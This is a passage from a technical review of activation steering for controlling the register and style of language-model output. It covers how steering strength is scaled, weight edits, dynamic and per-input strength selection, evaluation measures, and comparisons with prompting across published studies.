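|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A strength of 10 is a substantial change in this Llama model but less than 1% of a typical activation in Qwen. Within Qwen, this percentage also varies by token. The average of 1,577 comes from the prompt, including the formatting tokens at its start. Tokens in the answer average about 840, so a strength of 1,000 is larger than a typical activation there. Activations also grow with model size, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points out, so the same α can have a weaker effect in a larger model of the same family.

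Steering strengths are easy to misread. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) steers literary features with strengths of 8 to 14 on Llama and 200 to 1,200 on Gemma. Gemma's larger activations are a more likely cause of this gap than the paper's main explanation, which is that the two models' SAEs use different conventions for the length of decoder vectors. The paper's formula divides each vector by its length, so any such difference cancels out.

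One solution is to define α as a fraction of the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this separately for every token:

h' = h + α ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

With this definition, α = 0.3 always adds a vector 30% as long as the current activation. The paper's experiments use values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

However, a full activation length is a large unit. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model towards fear, reports activations of length 244 to 391 and difference-of-means vectors of length 33 to 59. Setting α = 1 on the activation scale would move the activation about seven times the distance between the average neutral example and the average fearful one.

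The distance between the average casual and average formal activations is arguably the more natural unit for strength. If v is the unscaled difference of these means, α = 1 moves the average casual activation to the average formal one. The numbers can be very different when v is scaled to length 1. Subbiah and colleagues scaled their vectors this way and used strengths of 30 and 58 at layers 16 and 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, but 4 and 8 at the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each strength was twice the average length of the original vectors, so all four would be roughly α = 2 on the unscaled vectors.

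The strength of the intervention also depends on the number of layers. Tran and colleagues apply the same α at 11 layers of Llama-3.2-3B, so their α of 0.5 is a much bigger intervention than an α of 0.5 at one of those layers.

### Editing the weights instead

Xu and Sheng change the model permanently rather than adding a vector during generation. Each transformer block (one layer, in the terms used so far) has output matrices that write its results to the residual stream. They replace every such matrix W with

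W' = W + α r rᵀ W

where r is the style direction, scaled to length 1. If the original matrix would have written y, the edited matrix writes

y' = y + α (r · y) r

The term r · y is the component of y along r. The edit multiplies this component by 1 + α and leaves everything at right angles to r alone. Take r = (1, 0), so that the first number is the component along the style direction, and compare the edit at α = 1.2 with adding 3r:

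| Original output | After the edit | After adding 3r |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4.4, 1) | (5, 1) |
| (−0.5, 1) | (−1.1, 1) | (2.5, 1) |

Addition moves both outputs the same distance towards the style. The edit instead amplifies each output's existing component along r, so it pushes the second output further from the style. It would not change an output with no component along r.

The edit also doesn't depend on the sign of r, because the two minus signs in r rᵀ cancel when r is replaced with −r. If the casual direction is exactly the reverse of the formal one, the formal and casual edits are identical, and the model will probably become more extreme in whichever register it already leans towards. With addition, the user can choose the register by changing the sign of α. With the edit, a negative α weakens the component, removing it at α = −1 and reversing it at α = −2, so that formal outputs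 become casual and casual ones formal.

The method can still work, since GPT-4 judged 95% of Xu and Sheng's edited answers to be in the requested style. Each of their vectors runs from neutral answers to a particular style, so the vectors for happy and sad need not be opposites. But the algebra implies that the blocks must already write something in the right direction on ordinary prompts. Xu and Sheng also say their edits can only activate patterns the model already has.

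α doesn't depend on the size of the activations because it multiplies a component of the model's own output. Xu and Sheng searched from 0.5 to 1.9 and found that the best values always fell between 1.1 and 1.4. The effect was much weaker at 1.0, which is surprising because the component's total multiplier (1 + α) only rises from 2 to between 2.1 and 2.4. One possible reason is that the edit applies to every block, and later blocks respond to what earlier ones have exaggerated.

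The edited model runs at its normal speed, but the steering strength stays fixed for every token and prompt unless the user switches between sets of weights.

### Changing the strength at each token

An answer that has started casually tends to continue casually, so it may need less steering as it goes on. Scalena and colleagues first tried lowering the strength steadily to zero over the course of the answer. This kept most of the effect and was more fluent than a constant strength, but the best starting value still differed from one property to another. Their second method, Dynamic Activation Composition, sets α separately for each token:

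1. Compute the probabilities of the next token twice, once without steering and once with α = 2.
2. From each list, keep the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p_top. Combine the two sets of tokens.
3. Rescale both lists so that the probabilities of these tokens add up to 1. Call the unsteered list p and the steered list q.
4. Set the strength for this token to

α = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2)

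KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)], which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ.

Suppose the only candidates are "don't" and "do not". Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 without steering, and 0.1 and 0.9 with strong formal steering. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36, so the method steers with α = 1.36. If strong steering changed the probabilities only to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence would be about 0.03 and the method would barely steer.

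In experiments that combined informality with a change of language, Scalena and colleagues found that this usually gave the best balance of steering and fluency, even though they had tuned the constant strength for comparison. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. For steering towards formal English alone, they publish detailed figures for one prompt, "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you." These are the increases in perplexity over an answer that the model gave after seeing four worked examples:

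| Method | Setting | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | α = 0.5 | 20.15 |
| Constant | α = 1 | 36.77 |
| Constant | α = 2 | 55.02 |
| Constant | α = 4 | 1,750.77 |
| Falling to zero | from α = 1 | 26.27 |
| Falling to zero | from α = 2 | 38.02 |
| Dynamic | p_top = 0.5 | 21.90 |
| Dynamic | p_top = 0.7 | 19.52 |
| Dynamic | p_top = 0.95 | 55.02 |

On this prompt, the dynamic method clearly beat a constant strength of 1 or more, but a constant strength of 0.5 did about as well, and a classifier rated that output as formal too. The dynamic method's advantage seems to be that the user doesn't have to find the right strength first, although they still have to choose a sensible value for p_top.

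Perplexity is also a doubtful measure here. At α = 1 the model wrote "I would suggest that you approach the individuals in question", which is stuffy but fluent. Its perplexity is probably high because the four examples were rewrites, and this sentence answers the request instead of rewriting it. At α = 4 the output began "Upon having having having", so the high perplexity does reflect a breakdown.

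A more basic weakness is that the divergence measures any change in the probabilities, whether or not it has to do with register. If α = 2 is already too strong, the steered list q will contain nonsense, the divergence will be large, and the method will steer harder. This may happen with informal English, since a constant strength of 2 produced "duh, duh's like" on the same prompt.

*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adapts the idea for AI agents, but a large divergence lowers α instead of raising it. The method tries several strengths and picks the largest one that keeps the divergence from the unsteered model's probabilities below a limit. This protects fluency better, but it may weaken steering at the tokens where formal and casual English differ most.

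### Choosing a strength for each input

Tran and colleagues keep α constant within an answer and search for the best value for each input. Their task was to rewrite Reddit comments in the style of another user. The search works as follows:

1. Find a workable starting strength between 0 and 1 on a sample input, by repeatedly halving the range.
2. For each new input, start from the average of the strengths chosen so far and generate a rewrite.
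3. If the rewrite is valid, raise α by 0.05 at a time until the text degenerates, then go back a step. If it isn't valid, lower α by 0.05 at a time until it is.
4. Search the small interval around this value for the highest score.

A rewrite is invalid if it ends by repeating itself, if it reaches the length limit with no sign of finishing, or if its probabilities have moved too far from the unsteered model's. The score in step 4 is

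score = α × length of the rewrite / (1 + penalty)

where the penalty grows as the probabilities drift from the unsteered model's or concentrate on a few tokens.

The table compares this search with fixed strengths on the development set, using Llama-3.2-3B. Both measures are cosine similarities between embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text. One measure uses embeddings trained to capture style, and the other uses embeddings trained to capture meaning.

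| Strength | Style match | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.807 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 |
| 0.4 | 0.307 | 0.874 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.689 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 |
| Search for each input | 0.480 | 0.694 |

With a fixed strength, the style match peaks at α = 0.5 and then declines, while meaning deteriorates quickly. The search achieves a better style match than any fixed strength, but it preserves less meaning than α = 0.5. The fairest comparison is with α = 0.6, which preserves about as much meaning as the search but has a style match of only 0.385.

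The choice of style measure also affects which strength looks best. Scores from a second style embedding, LUAR, are highest at α = 0.9, where most of the meaning is lost, so tuning on LUAR alone would select a useless setting.

It's slightly odd that the search works so well, because its score doesn't measure style or meaning. The search is based on the assumption that the strongest steering that still produces valid text is the best. Longer rewrites also score higher, although in the main Reddit test Llama's rewrites averaged only 88% of the original length. Some damaged text still passes the validity tests. In one published example, "practically untouchable" became "PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!".

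On Qwen3-4B, the search raised the average number of model calls per rewrite from 17.0 to 23.4. Most of these calls went to building the vector for a new author, so if the vector already existed, the search's extra calls would make up most of the total. Compared with a fixed α of 0.5, the search improved the style score from 0.704 to 0.756 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the meaning score from 0.819 to 0.848.

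A trained component could remove the need to search for a layer and a strength α. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) adds a vector at every layer and trains a small gate at each one to set the strength from the current activation. The model and the vectors stay fixed, but the user has to train the gates, and avoiding training is one of the main attractions of steering.

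### A tuning procedure

For a single register, a simple sweep is a reasonable start. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality above a chosen limit. Subbiah and colleagues similarly tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers for each vector, kept settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, and then refined the best one in steps of 0.1. They used only five questions, so differences between neighbouring steps may have been due to chance. The questions were also everyday ones, so the sweep did not test emails and summaries, on which many of the vectors had less effect.

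The following version takes these problems into account:

1. Collect 20 to 30 prompts from the task that the model will actually do, and set half of them aside.
2. Choose three or four layers between the middle of the model and about two-thirds of the way through. At each one, record the length of v and the average length of the activations in the answer.
3. Add v at one layer at a time, to every generated token. If v is an unscaled difference of means, try α = 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
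4. Read some of the outputs at each strength. Discard any setting where the text repeats itself, stops making sense or ignores the prompt.
5. Score the rest for register, coherence and meaning. Set minimum scores for coherence and meaning, and choose the setting with the strongest register that meets both.
6. Try smaller steps around that value, but ignore improvements too small to show up reliably on so few prompts.
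7. Test the result on the prompts set aside, next to α = 0. If some answers barely change while others fall apart, search for a strength per input instead of using one value for all of them.
8. Write down the layer, the tokens steered and both lengths along with α, so that someone else can reproduce the setting.

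## Which registers respond to steering, and how far

Steering can make a model's answers more formal, more casual, more conversational or easier to read, but it has had little success with rhyme. The size of the shift is harder to establish because the measures often disagree, especially once steering has damaged the text.

### Measuring a change of register

Researchers use trained classifiers, counts of surface features, model judges and human ratings.

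A classifier learns from labelled texts and scores new ones. It takes little compute and is consistent, but it can misjudge text unlike its training data, such as the text that strong steering produces. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used trained models to score the reading level of steered summaries. Steering a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at strengths above 2 made the text incoherent, and the scores contradicted each other.

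Counting contractions, pronouns and long words, as Biber did, lets anyone see why a text got its score. But these counts don't measure whether the text makes sense. "Closure necessitates closure necessitates closure" would score as very formal because it has long words, plenty of nouns and no contractions.

A model judge can score any register the researcher can describe. *DLM-SWAI* (An and Han, 2026) tested one such judge, GPT-5-mini, against human labels. It matched the labels for 89% of texts at three reading levels, but only 72% of texts that were polite, neutral or impolite. It recognised 86% of the neutral texts, 59% of the polite ones and 51% of the impolite ones. A judge like this may well miss a small change in politeness.

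Human raters, the obvious standard for judging formality, don't always agree. For *ParaGuide* (2023), native English speakers labelled very short emails as formal or informal, and their agreement was only 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much higher in *XFORMAL* (2021), between 0.56 and 0.67 for native speakers of French, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese, though the two studies used different statistics, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Forcing raters to call a short, borderline email either formal or informal probably also lowers agreement.

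The raters in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) gave each rewritten sentence separate scores from 0 to 100 for style, preservation of content and fluency. Separate scores show when a sentence has become formal but lost its meaning, which a single rating can hide.

### Early tests on Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues tested their vectors on 99 prompts. Fifty had one correct answer, such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?", and 49 left room for opinion or description, such as "Describe a piece of artwork." The vectors from restaurant reviews changed the sentiment of the subjective answers, more easily towards positive than negative, but hardly changed the factual answers. The emotion vectors also affected mainly the subjective answers.

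Register may depend less on the question than sentiment does. A sentiment analyser has nothing to detect in the answer "Leonardo da Vinci", but even a factual answer can be formal ("The painting is the work of Leonardo da Vinci") or casual ("that'd be da Vinci"). Konen and colleagues didn't test this. They published example outputs but no scores for their one contrast close to register, modern against Shakespearean English.

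In one example, the model had to define happiness. Steered towards modern English with α = 0.8, it gave a plain definition. Steered towards Shakespeare with α = 1.6, it described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow" and commends itself to the Lord. The wording is old-fashioned, but it sounds more like a sermon than a play. A few examples can't show how often the vector works.

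Konen and colleagues suspect that modern English tolerates less steering because the model already writes in modern English. Scalena and colleagues found a related asymmetry in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which writes formally by default. Subtracting the formal vector made its answers less formal, but subtracting the informal vector had no comparable effect because the usual answers contained little informality. A high formality score after steering is therefore evidence of a steering effect only when compared with the score at α = 0.

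### Thirty-six writing traits

Subbiah and colleagues ran a much broader test, with vectors for 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The conditions were close to ideal, because the researchers tuned each vector and then scored answers to the same kind of everyday question they had used to build it.

Six traits were among the ten most effective in both models, and six were among the ten least effective in both:

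| Most effective | Least effective |
|---|---|
| Formal tone | Tweet style |
| Informal tone | Rhyme |
| Bullet points | Screenplay |
| Step-by-step structure | Questions and answers |
| Rhetorical questions | Third-person perspective |
| Capitals for emphasis | Conditional expressions |

When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often stayed readable but didn't show the trait. Steering for emoji worked well only in Qwen, and steering for onomatopoeia (words that sound like what they mean) worked well only in Llama. Success in one model therefore only roughly predicts success in another of similar size.

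The ranking uses the final score for each trait, not the change from unsteered text. This favors formal tone, which is close to the model's default. The result for informal tone is more convincing evidence of steering, because the vector had to move the output away from that default.

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that affect the whole text and resemble the way models usually write, and worst for traits that are unconventional or matter only in certain places, such as rhyme at the ends of lines. This explanation fits formal tone and rhyme, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table very well. Rhetorical questions and capitalised words were easy to steer, even though they are local devices. Third-person perspective and screenplay format both affect the whole text, but they were hard to steer.

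How well a trait responds to steering may depend more on whether it requires different things at different points in the text. Steering adds the same vector at every token, which makes some words and punctuation marks more likely throughout. That is enough for traits that can appear almost anywhere, such as contractions or words in capitals. But rhyme needs a particular sound in a particular place, and a screenplay needs scene headings, names and speech in the right order. The unsteered part of the model's computation has to supply that structure.

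This explanation has exceptions too. Bullet points belong at the start of a line, although chat models write so many lists that a little steering may be enough to produce them. Conditional expressions can appear almost anywhere, yet they were hard to steer. Nobody has tested the explanation directly.

A low score may also result from how the vector was built. Ye and colleagues found that success depends heavily on which activations go into the vector. Subbiah and colleagues used the same method for all 36 traits, so a different one might have worked for screenplays.

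### Poetic language and rhyme

The result for rhyme seems to conflict with Xu and Sheng's weight edits, which included a poetic style and mostly passed GPT-4's check.

The two results are compatible if the model can adopt a poetic register without writing a poem. Poetic wording, imagery and unusual word order can appear in any sentence, but rhyme requires matching line endings. The definition of happiness in Konen and colleagues' paper is flowery and archaic but has neither rhyme nor metre.

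This also makes "poetic" a poor evaluation target unless the researcher defines it. Prose about moonlight may pass if the only criterion is elevated language, but it would fail if the criterion is verse. Subbiah and colleagues avoid this problem by treating rhyme, imagery, similes, personification and archaic language as separate traits.

### Moving a vector to summaries and emails

People want to use steering for more than answering everyday questions, so Subbiah and colleagues also tried their vectors on 125 summarisation tasks and 100 email-writing tasks. The source texts included news articles, forum posts, film reviews and scientific papers.

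Many traits became weaker, and more of them weakened in summaries than in emails. Headings and second-person narration transferred badly in both models. Tweet style went the other way and became much stronger in both. (Using several vectors at once weakened the traits further.)

The size of the drop is uncertain, because the measure changed along with the task. GPT-4.1-mini scored each trait from 0 to 100 on the everyday questions, while GPT-4o scored it from −2 to 2 on summaries and emails. A stricter judge could make a vector look weaker even if the writing hadn't changed. Some decline was also likely on any new test, because picking the best setting on five questions favours settings that happened to suit those questions.

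Differences between traits are better evidence, since the change of judge affected all of them. There is no obvious reason for GPT-4o to score headings too low but tweets too high. A simpler explanation is that the task was summarization, and a summary is already short, so it needs less change to read like a tweet.

Subbiah and colleagues think that summaries resist steering because they are usually impersonal. The source text may also contribute, since a model summarising a news article has a long passage of news prose in its context, and attention lets that passage influence every word of the summary. In either case, a formality vector that works on questions about coffee needs to be tested on emails before anyone relies on it for them.

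### Conversational answers

In *Controlling Language and Style of Multi-lingual Generative Language Models with Control Vectors*, Leino and Karlgren steered Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on English and Finnish, towards conversational English and towards an exaggeratedly jolly style. They used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The conversational examples came from podcast transcripts. Leino and Karlgren searched for informal words such as "gonna", "yeah" and "dude", and took two sentences on either side of each match. Another model, Mistral Large 2, corrected the transcripts and wrote a formal and a jolly version of each passage, which gave 157 sets of three versions.

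They added the vectors at every layer, then rescaled each activation to its original length. This keeps the activation's size constant and changes only its direction:

h' = (h + αu) · ‖h‖ / ‖h + αu‖

Here u is the steering vector for that layer. Mistral Large 2 then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that better matched the target style. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the result counted as a tie if the two choices differed. In English, the steered answer won 92% of comparisons for conversational style, with 7% ties, and 98% for jolly style, with 1% ties.

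These figures are impressive, but a win only means that the judge rated the difference as being in the right direction, and one added "yeah" might be enough for that. The judge, Mistral Large 2, had also written the jolly examples, so it was partly judging how well Poro imitated Mistral's jolly style. As a check, three graduate students judged ten of the answers. Their agreement was 0.92 for jolly style and 0.61 for conversational style, and it rose slightly when the judge's choices were included, but ten answers are too few to establish much.

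The useful range of strengths was narrow. Conversational steering worked with α at a magnitude of 0.05, but at 0.07 one answer ended by repeating "you're gonna" without stopping. "Gonna" was one of the words Leino and Karlgren used to find their examples. The vector may have represented that word more strongly than it represented conversation in general. Choosing examples without a word list would be a good test of this.

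### Reading level and politeness

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered the reading level of summaries in 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and report that they could control readability at every model size. Their results for the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, show how large the changes were on news articles. Higher scores mean more complex text, and a positive α steers towards simpler text:

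| α | Average complexity | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6.69 | 3.5 |
| −1 | 6.52 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.94 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5.40 | 5.7 |

At α = 1, the summaries became simpler by about one point. At α = 2, the average went back up and the spread doubled, probably because some summaries had broken down. Steering towards complex language had a smaller effect, and doubling the strength from −1 to −2 added little. Even the best result is small compared with the spread, so a reader who saw just one steered summary might not notice it was simpler.

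The evidence on politeness is less encouraging, but it comes from diffusion language models, an unusual kind that starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. An and Han tried to produce text at three reading levels and three levels of politeness, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. Activation steering produced the requested politeness in 31% of cases on one model and 42.5% on the other, and the requested reading level in 40.5% and 25.6%, respectively.

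Activation steering was a baseline in that experiment, and researchers often put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method. The results may be weak evidence about ordinary language models.

An and Han's own method doesn't use activations at all. It adapts one that An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, developed for ordinary models. That method works in three steps:

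1. Count how often each token appears in texts with the target characteristic and in other texts, and give each token a score for how typical it is of the target.
2. Each time the model is about to write a token, look up the scores of its most likely candidates.
3. Raise the probability of the candidates with the highest scores, then let the model choose.

An intervention that only favoured certain words led Llama-3.1-8B to produce the requested reading level 84.5% of the time and the requested politeness 77.2% of the time, as rated by GPT-4o. A good score from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that an activation vector represents anything more abstract than vocabulary.

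### What human readers notice

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) is the largest human study of steered text, and it concerns emotion. In it, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings. The researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards six emotions at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each participant read the answers to one of 19 prompts and rated every text from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy it was to understand.

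The table shows how strongly people perceived the target emotion. The last column is the correlation between their average ratings and the scores of an automatic emotion classifier:

| Emotion | Rating at α = 0 | Rating at α = 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
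| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Steering worked for every emotion except surprise. The text stayed comprehensible up to a steering strength of about 0.15 and then became less so, so Diallo and colleagues recommend strengths around that value. This value applies only to their setup, which steered every layer at once.

The six correlations average 0.776. Diallo and colleagues describe this in their abstract as agreement about quality, but they calculated it from ratings of emotion. Each correlation uses only eight points, one for each steering strength, and each point is an average across all participants and prompts. Under these conditions, two measures that both rise with α will correlate strongly even if they disagree about many individual texts.

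Individual readers disagreed. For emotions other than surprise, the reliability of a single rater was between 0.24 and 0.43, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten raters. One colleague's opinion on whether an output sounds angrier is therefore very weak evidence.

The classifier also missed changes that people noticed. Steering towards anger raised its anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2, but raised its disgust score above 0.5. Human readers perceived more anger, disgust and sadness. For most other emotions, the classifier showed an increase in the target emotion alone, while people perceived a mixture.

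Some of this should carry over to register. Readers of a steered formal email may find it colder or more pompous as well as more formal, and a formality classifier can't measure that. Averaging several raters' scores is also sensible for formality, because people agreed poorly about short emails. The strengths and correlations don't carry over, because a model can express fear by describing frightening events, whereas a change of register should not change the events described.

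Diallo and colleagues compared ratings of comprehensibility with three simple surface measures. Lexical density, the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words, matched the ratings best. Average word length was only weakly related to them. Formality scores often include word length, so a researcher who relied on it might not notice that the text was becoming hard to follow.

### Why a vector fails on some inputs

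Steering can work on average and still fail on many questions. In Braun's experiments with two-choice questions, steering made the target answer less likely for about a third of all questions. For individual traits, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

He looked for the cause in the pairs of examples used to compute each vector. With Δᵢ again standing for the difference within pair i, he compared the typical length of a single difference with the length of their average, v:

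ratio = (average of ‖Δᵢ‖) / ‖v‖

The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way. It grows when they point in different directions, because they partly cancel out and make v shorter. The ratio was about 2 for the traits that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

These numbers imply surprisingly little agreement. If there are many differences of equal length, and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c, the ratio is about 1/√c. A ratio of 2 then means c = 0.25, and a ratio of 4 means c ≈ 0.06. Even for the easiest traits, the differences from two pairs of examples point in only loosely similar directions.

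A second predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate along v. The measure, d', is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each set:

d' = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along v, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d' is 1 and many negative examples lie further along v than many positive ones, so shifting every example by the same amount can't suit them all.

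Steering may be more reliable for register than Braun's results suggest. Braun measured a single choice between two answers, whereas a page of text contains hundreds of small choices. A vector can push some of these the wrong way and still make the page more casual overall. Leino and Karlgren's results seem to support this. Their steered English answers were more conversational than the unsteered versions in 92% of cases, tied in 7%, and less conversational in only 1%. But they used one model and one set of questions, and Diallo and colleagues found that the prompt affected how comprehensible the steered text was.

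Better examples may not solve the problem. Braun tried seven types of prompt for collecting the activations, some with explicit instructions and some with worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no prompt type clearly outperformed the others. On average, steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions.

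Adding instructions did make the differences within a set agree much more closely. With instructions, ten pairs usually produced nearly the same vector as 500. Steering didn't become more reliable, though, so some of the agreement probably came from the instructions themselves, which were the same in every pair. The ratio for a formality vector is therefore best compared only with ratios for vectors built the same way. A low ratio from prompts that all begin "Write formally" may come mostly from the repeated instruction.

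## Steering compared with asking in the prompt

For ordinary registers such as formal, casual or poetic, asking in the prompt usually works at least as well as a plain steering vector, and it takes a minute to try. A vector is more useful for adjusting how strong a style is or reinforcing an instruction the model follows only some of the time.

### Eight styles in Llama-3-8B

Xu and Sheng compared their weight edit with a system prompt on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 320 harmless chat prompts. The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic and rap, plus two languages, Chinese and French. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preferences between answers, with 10,000 examples per style. GPT-4 scored each answer's quality out of 10 and separately labelled whether it was in the requested style.

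| Method | Quality, all eight styles | Share in style | Quality, poetic | Share in style, poetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style | 7.89 | 0 | 7.85 | 0 |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 0.99 | 7.58 | 0.97 |
| DPO | 7.71 | 0.82 | 7.93 | 0.89 |
| Edit, α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 0.45 | 5.15 | 0.42 |
| Edit, tuned α | 7.13 | 0.95 | 7.17 | 0.92 |
| Tuned edit, then DPO | 7.95 | 0.96 | 8.12 | 0.97 |

For single styles, Xu and Sheng's figures put the system prompt slightly ahead of the edit on adherence and half a point ahead on quality. This contradicts their claim that the edit matches system prompts on quality and has "substantially higher style adherence". The result isn't very surprising, since they computed each vector from the model's reaction to a style prompt. The edit did beat DPO on adherence. Combining the edit with DPO gave the best quality, but it brings back the training that steering is supposed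 to avoid.

Xu and Sheng say that a weak edit fails to induce the style, which explains the low adherence at α = 1.0 but not the low quality. The unedited model scored 7.89 for quality and the stronger edit 7.13, so a weaker edit should score somewhere in between. The reason may be that they told GPT-4 to take style into account when scoring quality, so a plain answer would lose marks when the target was a poem. But the unedited model's answers were plain too, so this explanation works only if GPT-4 graded those without a target style, and Xu and Sheng don't say whether it did.

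The edit's best result is on mixed styles. Adding two vectors put 95% of answers in a pessimistic and poetic style, with a quality of 7.36, and 92% in a poetic style with emoji, with a quality of 7.12. The system prompt reached 75%, with a quality of 7.55. However, Xu and Sheng give a single prompt score for both mixtures, and the prompts they publish are all for single styles. A better prompt might close the gap.

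### Rankings on hundreds of concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a much larger comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 target concepts for each model and layer. A model judge scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the question and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the questions and used the best strength on the other half. A language model wrote the prompts for the prompting condition.

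Prompting scored 0.894 on average, compared with 0.543 for a vector trained by gradient descent, 0.239 for difference of means and 0.165 for SAE features. Prompting also scored much higher on the larger model, rising from about 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 on Gemma-2-9B.

These numbers are weaker evidence about register than they seem. The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels are often about particular tokens rather than anything abstract. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that the benchmark checks for side effects only through relevance and fluency.

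Several later methods have narrowed the gap:

- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* filters the difference of means, keeping the directions in which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. This needs no training.
- *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network that produces a vector from a written description.
- *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter that reads an instruction and adjusts the activations at each token.
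- Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, train a vector for every layer to reproduce what a prompt does to the activations.

The table gives scores on Gemma-2-9B. The concepts and judges varied between rows, so each method's score is best compared with the prompting score in the same row.

| Method | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 1.075 |
| Filtered difference of means | 0.84 | 1.03 |
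| Network that produces vectors, new concepts | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| Adapter, new concepts | 1.036 | 1.060 |
| Adapter, *AxBench* concepts | 1.059 | 1.049 |
| Trained vectors at every layer | 1.120 | 1.075 |

Steering has therefore overtaken prompting on this benchmark, but only with training, and by very little on the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, Heyman and Vandeputte's method had a bigger lead (0.871 against 0.731), but the steered answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also defends SAEs, showing that with better-chosen features they perform almost as well as a form of fine-tuning, though that fine-tuning method scored well below prompting.

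### Broad styles and exact wording

A test by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, is closer to register. One of its three domains is "language features", with targets at three levels of detail. For redundancy, the general aim is to be more repetitive, the strategy is to restate each point in other words, and the exact wording is to include "(i.e.,". These are the overall scores for Gemma-2-9B, from 0 to 4:

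| Target | Prompt | Prompt with three pairs of examples | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | 2.72 | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| Strategy | 3.03 | 3.14 | 2.78 |
| Exact wording | 3.21 | 3.19 | 0.14 |

With general aims, the vector also beat the plain prompt on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, though not the prompt with examples. Each level has only eight targets, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the sharp drop on exact wording is too large for that.

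This is fairly encouraging for steering register, because "write more formally" is a general aim. Results for emotional tone are similar. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a score of 89.4 out of 100 for its filtered vectors on Gemma, compared with 76.7 for prompting, and the filtered vectors also led on Llama and Qwen. But the prompt was one short, generic instruction, while the vectors had settings tuned for each emotion. Ordinary difference-of-means vectors did slightly better than the prompt on Gemma and much worse on Llama.

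Heyman and Vandeputte offer an explanation for the failure on exact wording. They ran the same answers through a model with and without the instruction that had produced them, and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore also tried a strength that depends on the current activation:

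h' = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

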